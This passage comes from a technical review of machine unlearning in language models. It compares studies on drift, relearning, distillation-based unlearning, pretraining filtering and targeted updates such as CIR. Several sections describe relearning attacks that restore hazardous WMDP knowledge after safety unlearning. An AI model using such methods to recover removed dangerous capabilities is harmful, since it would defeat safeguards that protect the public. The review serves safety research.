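Luo and colleagues also fine-tuned two published models, Qwen2.5-Coder with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights, on Python code rewritten to use a single style of indentation or string formatting. They saw a similar separation of timescales only "in limited cases", and they did not report a relearning test. It is therefore uncertain how long this kind of erasure takes in a large model, or whether it happens at all for individual facts.

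### Old facts that come back and then fade

Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026) found a similar split for facts but explained it differently in *When Forgetting is not Catastrophic*. They pretrained a transformer on two groups of invented biographies, A and B, then fine-tuned it on new people whose answers overlapped only with those in group B. The model's recall of group A collapsed, partly recovered even though those biographies never reappeared, and then slowly declined.

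Palit and colleagues reproduced this in a small associative memory, much like the toy memory in the theory section but with keys that share a component:

$$k_i = \sqrt{\alpha}\,\mu + \sqrt{1-\alpha}\,e_i$$

where μ is common to all the keys and e_i is specific to one fact. In a space with many dimensions, any two keys then overlap by about α. Training on new facts therefore pushes the hidden states of all the old facts in the same direction, towards the new answers. The facts in group A have different answers, so the model can no longer retrieve them. But the differences between their hidden states barely change, and Palit and colleagues could restore recall almost entirely by removing the part of the update that caused the shared shift.

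The recovery depends on normalisation, which rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. Once the model has learned the new facts individually, a large shared shift obscures the details that distinguish them, so training reverses the shift and the old facts become accessible again. However, smaller changes specific to each fact keep building up and cause the slow decline.

In the slow decline that Palit and colleagues describe, each old fact moves towards the answers of new facts with similar keys rather than drifting randomly, so the choice of new data affects which old facts fade. If this also happens in large models, a developer might erase a fact sooner by training on suitable new facts than by relying on noise.

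### When relearning no longer worked

Unlike these two studies, *Unlearning Isn't Deletion* (Xu, Yue and colleagues, 2026) used an unlearning loss. It varied both the learning rate and the number of unlearning requests a model handled one after another. In its main experiments, Yi-6B, a language model with six billion weights, was trained to forget computer code and abstracts of scientific papers, then fine-tuned on the forgotten material. The table shows its accuracy when gradient ascent was the unlearning method.

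| Learning rate | Requests | Forget set, unlearned | Forget set, relearned | Retain set, unlearned | Retain set, relearned |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | – | 78.9% | – | 65.5% | – |
| 0.000003 | 100 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 100 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
| 0.00003 | 6 | 36.3% | 70.5% | 36.1% | 58.7% |
| 0.00003 | 100 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

After a hundred unlearning requests at a low learning rate, the forgotten material was still easy to recover, and after six requests at a high rate, most of it was still recoverable. Relearning failed only when a high rate was combined with many requests. This fits the idea that accumulated change matters, but it doesn't show whether the loss came from random drift or from the steady push of gradient ascent.

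The failure to relearn is weak evidence of erasure, because the model had also lost nearly all its accuracy on the retain set. Xu and colleagues used no more data for relearning than the model had been trained to forget. A badly damaged model might need more than that to learn anything, even if traces of the old material remained.

Xu and colleagues measured how far the models' hidden states had moved. For each layer, they found the two directions in which the original model's activations varied most, measured how far the average activation had shifted along them, and averaged the shifts across layers. With 100 requests, the average shift was 9.6 at the lowest learning rate, 11.5 at the middle one and 133 at the highest. After relearning, it fell to 2.1 and 1.4 at the two lower rates but only to 105 at the highest. Measures of how well the activation patterns lined up, and of how sensitive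 the predictions were to each weight, showed similar differences.

Such measurements can distinguish between models that all seem to have forgotten, but their values can't be compared across unlearning methods. In Llama-3-8B-Instruct, gradient ascent at a low learning rate shifted the hidden states by 1.79, and relearning raised accuracy on the forget set from 0.1% to 73.2%. NPO at a higher learning rate shifted them less, by 1.26, yet relearning raised accuracy only from 20.6% to 43.6%.

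Xu and colleagues also looked for lasting forgetting without a general collapse. The method that came closest combined gradient difference with WAGLE, which updates only the weights it identifies as most influential. After 50 requests, Yi-6B's accuracy on the forget set had fallen from 78.9% to 27.8%, and training on unrelated text raised it only to 31.5%. Accuracy on the retain set fell substantially, from 65.5% to 51.4%, but didn't collapse.

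Training on unrelated text recovered less in the WAGLE model than in one unlearned with gradient ascent, whose forget-set accuracy rose from zero to 65.7%. But Xu and colleagues did not train the WAGLE model on the forget set, which is a much harder test. In their main experiments, training on even a tenth of the forget set could restore performance. They therefore call the forgetting only "seemingly irreversible". Rounding the weights was a weaker test than relearning, as it was for Siddiqui and colleagues' classifiers. Rounding to 4 bits recovered nothing from a gradient-ascent model that relearning restored to 78.2%.

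RMU at the high learning rate gave another hint of selective loss. Accuracy fell to 5.1% or less on both sets. Relearning raised it to 56.8% on the retain set, 9 points below the original model, but only to 45.5% on the forget set, 33 points below the original.

### A lost first language

Some traces of earlier training can remain even after a model has forgotten nearly everything. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) modelled what happens to children who are adopted abroad and lose their first language. They trained speech-recognition networks on one language, such as German, then switched abruptly to another, such as French. Within about 4,000 updates, accuracy on German had fallen to 25.9%, almost the same as the 25.4% for scrambled input. The researchers measured this by connecting the part of the network that processes sound, which kept changing, to the original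 part that produces German text, so some of the decline may reflect a growing mismatch between the two.

When retrained on German, the networks reached 70% accuracy in 14.3% fewer steps than networks that had heard only French (95% confidence interval: 12.3% to 16.2%). They also needed 12.8% fewer steps than networks that had switched from English to French, so learning just any language before French could not explain most of the advantage. Swapping layers between networks showed that the advantage came mainly from the lowest layers, which process simple features of sound.

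The trace in those layers stopped fading and levelled off during training on French. Plantinga and colleagues kept the learning rate constant after an initial warm-up, so a falling learning rate could not have caused this. We would not expect it from random drift alone either. One possible reason is that French relies on some of the same sound features, so training on it keeps them intact.

The networks still needed about 86% of the usual training to learn German again, so most of the benefit of their early exposure had gone. They had also switched languages long before they finished learning German. They may have retained information about sounds rather than words.

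*Binding-Specific Relearning Savings for Test-Time Continual Learning* (Zhou, 2026) found a saving of similar size for individual facts. Zhou taught Qwen2.5-1.5B invented facts, then trained it on about 3,000 others without repeating the originals. Relearning the originals took about 18% fewer updates than learning facts the model had never seen. The model also relearned them faster than a control that had seen the same names and answers but never the correct pairings, so familiarity with the words does not fully explain the saving. However, the model had only partly forgotten the facts when the test began.

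### What happens to everything else

Random drift can erode knowledge a developer wants to keep as well as the knowledge they want to remove. In Luo and colleagues' grammar, the network remained good at using the kept rules because the fine-tuning data continued to exercise them. Any other ability that the data left out would have been as exposed to drift as the deleted rules. To remove one fact from a language model through drift, a developer would need fine-tuning data that covered everything else the model should keep.

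*Forgetting in Language Models* (2026) reports that mixing pretraining data into fine-tuning greatly reduces the loss of other abilities. A developer could therefore continue training on a broad sample of that data, leave out the data to be forgotten, and wait for the unwanted knowledge to fade. But rare facts missing from the sample could fade too, and long training on most of the original data would begin to require as much compute as retraining.

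A higher learning rate would make the model forget sooner. If the forgetting comes from random drift, multiplying the rate by ten should make it happen a hundred times sooner. But a higher rate also makes the training more destructive. Zhou tried to force deeper forgetting by training on wrong answers at a high learning rate. This nearly eliminated the difference between facts the model had learned and facts it hadn't, but only because the model had stopped working. Its perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts text, had risen to about 1,900.

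It is also unclear whether drift would work the same way during unlearning. Luo and colleagues removed rules by leaving them out, so the pressure against them weakened once the network had stopped using them. Gradient ascent has no natural stopping point, so it could ruin the model before random drift had much effect. Researchers could test this by running the grammar experiment with an unlearning loss and measuring, at each stage, how well the network recognised the deleted rules and used the kept ones.

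## Tests that rebuild the network or target the update more precisely

Waiting for drift is slow and puts everything else the model knows at risk. A developer who wants a faster method can either train a new network without the old weights or keep the old weights and look for a better update. Both methods also test the argument. If hidden knowledge survives because the unlearned model inherits the pretrained weights, a new network that learns only from that model's outputs should lack it. If no small update can erase a fact, a more precisely targeted one should also fail.

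### The same outputs from different starting weights

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of inheritance directly in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*. To study the removal of Korean, they pretrained a model with 100 million weights on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, and a counterfactual model on the English alone. In a parallel experiment with 300 million weights, they tried to remove multiplication and division while keeping addition and subtraction.

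They began with an ideal form of unlearning. They trained the bilingual model to copy the counterfactual model's next-token probabilities on English and Korean text until the two models' outputs were almost the same. They trained a randomly initialized network the same way. Then they trained both copies and the counterfactual model on Korean for 500 steps, using ten learning rates and recording the best result at each point. The copy that started from the bilingual weights learned Korean much faster than the other two models, which learned at about the same rate. The arithmetic experiment gave the same result.

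Both copies had imitated the same model on the same text, so the difference must have come from their starting weights. A model can therefore behave almost exactly like one that never had the knowledge while its weights still contain much of that knowledge.

The copying took a full pass through the pretraining text and, for the language models, used the same peak learning rate as pretraining, so it was not a brief round of fine-tuning either. Lee and colleagues did not report how far the weights moved, but there is no reason to assume the distance was small after that much training. In Luo and colleagues' bilingual model, by contrast, 1,000 steps of training on English removed most of the advantage in relearning French. One possible reason for the difference is that Lee and colleagues kept feeding Korean text to their model, which may have kept its internal representations of Korean in use.

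### Learning from an unlearned teacher

A developer who already had a counterfactual model would not need to unlearn anything, so Lee and colleagues replaced that model with ones produced by ordinary unlearning methods, namely gradient difference, RMU or MaxEnt. MaxEnt trains a model to give every possible next token the same probability when it reads forget-set text. MaxEnt raised the bilingual model's loss on Korean from 3.47 to 12.38, close to the loss for a uniform distribution over the vocabulary. The loss on English rose only from 4.94 to 4.99.

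Next, they distilled each unlearned model by training a student with random starting weights to copy that model's outputs. The students relearned the unwanted abilities much more slowly than the unlearned models did, and in some cases almost as slowly as the counterfactual model.

The students lacked the hidden knowledge because they learned only from the teacher's outputs, not its weights. An unlearned teacher might still represent the meaning of a Korean sentence in its middle layers but predict every next token with equal probability. The student minimizes its loss by making the same predictions, which it can do without understanding Korean. The teacher still predicts English text well, so the student has to learn English to match it.

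The student would certainly lack a fact if neither the teacher's outputs nor the training text revealed it. These experiments don't meet that condition, because the students read the original pretraining text, including the Korean and the multiplication problems, even though their training didn't reward predicting it correctly. Kodama and colleagues ran a stricter test on small logical networks, leaving the clause to be forgotten out of the distillation data.

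Distillation can also pass on whatever unlearning failed to suppress in the teacher. The RMU teacher still solved 6.8% of multiplication and division problems, compared with 1.3% for the MaxEnt teacher, and its student was less resistant to relearning than the MaxEnt student. The RMU teacher had also kept less of its addition and subtraction, at 62% compared with 80% for the MaxEnt teacher.

Distilling into a new network took as many training steps as pretraining the original, but it required less labelling. The unlearning methods used less than 0.01% of the pretraining data as labelled examples, whereas retraining without the unwanted material requires someone to find all of it first.

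### Damaging the weights before distilling

To reduce the cost, Lee and colleagues developed a method called UNDO, which starts the student from a damaged version of the unlearned model instead of from random weights:

$$\theta_{\text{start}} = (1-\alpha)\,\theta_{\text{unlearned}} + \alpha\beta N$$

Here N is a set of random weights like those used to start an ordinary training run. The coefficient α controls how much of the old model is replaced, and β controls the size of the noise. With both at 1, the student starts from entirely random weights. The student then learns to copy the undamaged unlearned model until it reaches at least 95% of that model's performance on the retained task or completes one pass through the pretraining data.

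Lee and colleagues scored robustness by performance P on the forgotten task after relearning:

$$R = \frac{P_{\text{UNDO}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}{P_{\text{filtered}} - P_{\text{unlearned}}}$$

The filtered model is the counterfactual model. If relearning brought multiplication accuracy to 80% in the unlearned model, 20% in the filtered model and 35% in the UNDO model, R would be 0.75.

The UNDO experiments used values of α from 0.1 to 0.8, with β fixed at 0.1. Robustness rose with α, and so did the training needed to repair the student. For Korean, the relationship was roughly linear, and an α of 0.2 made a noticeable difference. For arithmetic, the benefit became meaningful at about 0.55. At its strongest, UNDO was as robust as retraining on filtered data while using 60% to 80% of the compute. At an α of 0.6, the repair took around 35% of the pretraining data for language and 20% for arithmetic.

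Changing α had much more effect than changing β, which is surprising if the noise destroys the old knowledge. With α at 0.6 and β at 0.1, the starting point is 0.4 times the old weights plus 0.06 times the random ones. If the two sets of weights are about the same size, the old weights contribute almost seven times as much as the noise. With β at zero, there is no noise, and dividing every weight by 1 − α would restore the unlearned model exactly. The damage alone therefore removes little or no information.

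Any removal must happen mostly during distillation, which repairs the network after its weights are shrunk. Shrinking the weights disrupts the network's computations, and distillation rebuilds the ones needed to reproduce the teacher's outputs. Siddiqui and colleagues' Weight Distortion works the same way. In both methods, the final distance from the original weights reflects how much of the network the training had to rebuild.

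Results on a published model were weaker. Lee and colleagues applied UNDO to Gemma-2-2B, a Google model with about two billion weights, to remove hazardous knowledge covered by WMDP. They set α to 0.25 and β to zero, then distilled on 300 million tokens, 0.015% of the amount Google used for pretraining. UNDO made MaxEnt and RMU more resistant to a range of relearning attacks, but it lowered average MMLU accuracy by about five percentage points. Other robust methods had a similar trade-off between resistance and general performance.

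Larger values of α did more damage than such a short repair could reverse. MMLU accuracy, originally 55%, was 49% after repair at an α of 0.25, 37% at 0.35 and 25% at 0.6, which is no better than guessing. Lee and colleagues expect a developer with the original data and more compute to do better, but the experiment does not show how much better.

### Keeping the knowledge out during pretraining

A developer who has not yet pretrained the model can try to keep the knowledge from spreading through the network. The simplest way is to filter it out of the data. *DETER* cites *Deep Ignorance*, by Kyle O'Brien and colleagues, as evidence that filtering is substantially more durable than later unlearning. Gradient routing, proposed by Alex Cloud and colleagues, blocks some gradients during training to confine chosen computations to particular weights. Deleting those weights should remove the knowledge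 if none of it has leaked elsewhere.

*DETER* combines filtering with active suppression. Its researchers trained four models, ranging from 113 million to just over a billion weights, on educational web pages, with medicine as a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge. They used a classifier to rank the pages by medical content and removed the highest-ranked ones until they had cut 20% of the tokens. After every 50 ordinary training steps, they took one step of gradient ascent on the most medical of the removed pages.

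They then fine-tuned each model on PubMed, a collection of biomedical texts, and counted the tokens it needed to predict such texts as well as a model pretrained on everything. The table gives the results in millions of tokens. Token filtering hides both individual medical words and whole passages. The researchers applied RMU to a filtered model after pretraining.

| Model weights | Filtering | Token filtering | Filtering, then RMU | Filtering with suppression |
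|---|---|---|---|---|
| 113 million | 0.13 | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.39 |
| 224 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.47 |
| 521 million | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.16 | 1.58 |
| 1,030 million | 0.10 | 0.23 | 0.15 | 2.09 |

For the largest model, suppression multiplied the training needed to reach the target by about 20, while RMU increased it by less than 50%. Suppression had little effect on the loss on general text, though it did more damage to biology than filtering alone. But every model reached the target, and 2.09 million tokens is only 0.01% of the model's pretraining tokens.

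The suppressed models took longer to learn medicine than models that had seen little of it. Removing all medical knowledge from a model can only make it as slow to learn medicine as a model that never had any. Some of the difference could come from medical text that the filter missed, since suppression might have reduced the effects of that text. But token filtering removes more of it and only raised the training needed to 0.23 million tokens in the largest model. Suppression therefore probably also left the weights in a state from which medicine was harder to learn. Resistance to relearning is thus a different property from removal, even when researchers measure both with the same test.

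The test also gives little evidence about individual facts. The largest filtered model needed only 100,000 tokens to match the loss of one that had trained on far more medical text. That is too little text to teach most of medicine, so the model probably learned the style and vocabulary of PubMed. On medical questions, the suppressed model kept a higher loss than the filtered one even after much longer fine-tuning, although by then token filtering had caught up with suppression.

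Starting to suppress medical knowledge later in pretraining made it harder to relearn. In the model with 521 million weights, suppression from the beginning increased the tokens needed for relearning by a factor of 13.5, and suppression over only the last 40% of pretraining increased them by a factor of 16. The researchers kept the number of suppression steps the same and approximately matched the loss on general text. These results do not support the idea that knowledge is easy to remove only before it spreads through the network, because then starting early should have helped most. Early suppression did less damage to biology knowledge in that model, so there may still be a reason to begin early.

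### Choosing the layers that look up the fact

The strongest challenge to the argument comes from methods that keep the pretrained weights but target the update more precisely. In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2024) restricted training to parts of Gemma-7B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3-8B. They compared training the parts they found by causal tracing with training the MLP layers that seem to look up facts. To find the lookup layers for facts about athletes, they trained probes to read each athlete's sport from the hidden states and chose the layers where accuracy rose quickly, from layer 2 to layer 7 or 8.

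In one test, they tried to make the models forget which athletes play basketball. The table shows how often the models still gave the right sport, first when completing a sentence like those in the training data and then when answering a multiple-choice question.

| Weights trained | Sentence completion | Multiple choice |
|---|---|---|
| Lookup layers | 0.2% | 11.0% |
| Parts found by causal tracing | 20.1% | 84.9% |
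| All MLP layers | 0.0% | 27.9% |
| The whole model | 0.0% | 19.6% |

Causal tracing measures effects on the model's output, so it tends to select the parts that extract an answer rather than the parts that supply it. Training those parts can block one route to the answer and leave others open. In a related experiment, the researchers taught the models the wrong sports for 16 or 64 athletes. When they edited the parts that causal tracing had selected, probes could still read the true sport almost perfectly from the models' early layers. Probes were much less able to read it after edits to the lookup layers.

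For a relearning test, Guo and colleagues retrained the models on the true sports of half of these athletes and tested them on the other half. The models recovered as much as 63% of the forgotten information after edits guided by causal tracing and about 20% after edits to the lookup layers. Guessing among the three sports would be right about a third of the time, so a result of 20% probably means the models were still giving the false answers they had learned. It doesn't show that the true answers were gone.

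The appendix also reports that training the whole model, all its MLP layers or a random selection of parts worked about as well in the relearning test as training the lookup layers. The experiment is therefore better evidence that causal tracing chose a bad place to edit than that the lookup layers are uniquely good. For a more varied set of facts, no choice of weights let the models relearn more than 7%, and Guo and colleagues concluded that the test was too weak to distinguish between the choices.

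The study reported the size of some edits as the number of weights changed rather than how far the weights moved. One experiment set about six million weights to zero, less than 0.1% of the model. When the same number of weights was deleted, edits to the lookup layers generally carried over better to multiple-choice questions, but this comparison did not include relearning. Without a weight distance and a stronger relearning test, the study can't settle whether a small update erased any fact.

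### Removing shared directions from the update

Even within the right layer, an update can change much more than the target fact. For example, Sondej and Yang (2025) report in *Collapse of Irrelevant Representations (CIR) Ensures Robust and Non-Disruptive LLM Unlearning* that an update that makes a model less likely to say that the capital of France is Paris also weakens "The capital of Spain is Madrid" 84% as much. The two sentences produce similar activations, and most of the update acts on what they have in common.

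They argue that this is why unlearning is so easy to reverse. Further training on other facts repairs the shared representations, and the forgotten fact comes back with them. The toy memory can show how this would work. Suppose that, as in Palit and colleagues' version, each key combines a shared direction m with its own direction e:

$$k_i = 0.8\,m + 0.6\,e_i$$

Any two keys then overlap by 0.64. Suppose also that the memory holds very many facts and that training has made each key return exactly its own answer. The shared direction can't distinguish one fact from another, so the memory stores the first answer, v₁, almost entirely along e₁. An ordinary unlearning step subtracts v₁k₁ᵀ, while a selective one subtracts (v₁/0.6)e₁ᵀ.

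| | Output for fact 1 | Error in every other fact |
|---|---|---|
| After the ordinary step | 0 | −0.64v₁ |
| After then retraining on the other facts | 0.64v₁ | 0 |
| After the selective step | 0 | 0 |
| After then retraining on the other facts | 0 | 0 |

After the ordinary step, retraining corrects the error in the other facts by adding 0.64v₁ to the output for every key, including the first. This restores the forgotten answer to 64% of its original strength, even though the retraining data never included it. The selective step leaves no error in the other facts for retraining to correct. If v₁ has length 1, the ordinary step has length 1 and the selective step has length about 1.67, but the selective step works because of its direction.

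Sondej and Yang estimate the shared directions from data. The ordinary update to a layer is the product of its incoming activations a and the gradient g at its output. They subtract from a its component along the average activation, then its components along the 24 directions p in which the activations vary most:

$$a' = a - (a\cdot\hat{m})\,\hat{m}, \qquad a_{\text{pure}} = a' - \sum_{i=1}^{24}(a'\cdot p_i)\,p_i$$

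where m̂ is the average activation scaled to length 1. They do the same to the gradient with 36 directions, then use the two results to compute the update. They apply this only to MLP layers, with an objective that pushes the layers' outputs on forget-set text away from the original ones.

They tested the method on Llama-3.1-8B with 112 biology questions and 165 cybersecurity questions from WMDP, and stopped unlearning once the loss on Wikipedia text had risen by 0.1%. Following Deeb and Roger, they then retrained the model on four fifths of the facts for 100 passes and tested it on the rest. On biology, CIR reduced accuracy after relearning by 80 times as much as the best earlier method, even though they allowed the earlier methods a 3% rise in loss. The ratio is large because the earlier methods achieved so little. Accuracy can't fall by more than 100 percentage points, so the best of them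 lowered it by at most 1.25 points.

In some cybersecurity tests run while developing the method, Sondej and Yang aimed unlearning at layers 6 to 12. Accuracy after relearning was 57.2% with Circuit Breakers alone, 43.7% when they added CIR, and 37.4% when they also changed the objective to act on the MLP outputs. They allowed loss to rise by 0.5% and did not train on a retain set. Guessing would give 25%, so some knowledge still seemed to remain. But they suspect that some questions are easy to guess, since the right answer was the longest option in 52% of those where relearning raised accuracy.

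Across 50 unlearning runs with various settings, relearning never raised accuracy above its level at the point in unlearning when the loss on the retain set had risen by 0.1%. The forgetting achieved by that point lasted, but relearning usually reversed any that came later. This fits their explanation, but they chose 0.1% by trial and error as the highest threshold at which the pattern held, so the pattern needs checking on new runs.

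The relearning test also favours a method like CIR. Training on other facts mainly affects the directions that facts share, and CIR removes those directions from its updates. CIR could therefore pass even if another copy of the fact remained in the attention layers, which it doesn't change. Deeb and Roger acknowledged that a method could pass their test by hiding each fact separately, and CIR's fact-specific updates come close to doing that. A harder test would be to train the model on the forgotten facts themselves, with a counterfactual model as the control.

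Testing the model in another language could also reveal surviving copies. In a smaller Llama model, an ordinary update against the English sentence about Paris weakened the German version 54% as much as the English one, the Russian version 16% as much and the Portuguese version 4% as much. Sondej and Yang conclude that unlearning would have to cover other languages too.

The paper does not report how far CIR moved the weights. The method uses few passes through a small amount of text, which suggests a small update, but the toy example shows that a selective update can be larger than an ordinary one. The study therefore doesn't establish whether a small update erased the facts. It does show that changing a model's pretrained weights, rather than replacing them, can let the model pass a test that earlier methods failed, with almost no loss of general performance.

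### Distance, location and inheritance

Lee and colleagues provide the clearest evidence that inherited weights carry hidden knowledge, because their two copies differed only in their starting weights. But their results don't isolate the effect of distance, because raising α moves the student further from the unlearned model and also damages more of the network and lengthens the repair. Shrinking every weight by a quarter is a large change in distance that removes nothing by itself. FRP has the same problem, because its resistance came with both a large distance and a deliberate choice of weights.

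Which layers an update changes seems to matter less than the direction of the update. In Sondej and Yang's development tests, applying Circuit Breakers to any of five groups of layers gave an accuracy after relearning of 55.2% to 57.3%. With CIR and the new objective, accuracy ranged from 37.4% to 48.2%, so even the worst group did better than the best result for Circuit Breakers. Choosing the right layers helped only once the update had stopped acting on what the facts have in common. Guo and colleagues' results are compatible with this, since training the whole model worked about as well as training the lookup layers.

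Other methods train against simulated relearning attacks or look for weights at which small changes barely affect the loss. Sharpness-aware minimisation takes the second approach, but in Lee and colleagues' synthetic tasks it lost much of its effect under stronger relearning.

Researchers have so far tested rebuilding and targeting in different ways. Lee and colleagues tested relearning by training directly on the unwanted material, and they had a model that had never learned it for comparison, but they studied broad abilities in small models. Sondej and Yang studied individual facts in a much larger model, but they retrained on other facts and had no such comparison model. Their code is public, so it would be easy to repeat a run and measure the distance. Testing for removal would be harder, but researchers could apply CIR to one of Lee and colleagues' small models or to a model pretrained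 on invented biographies.
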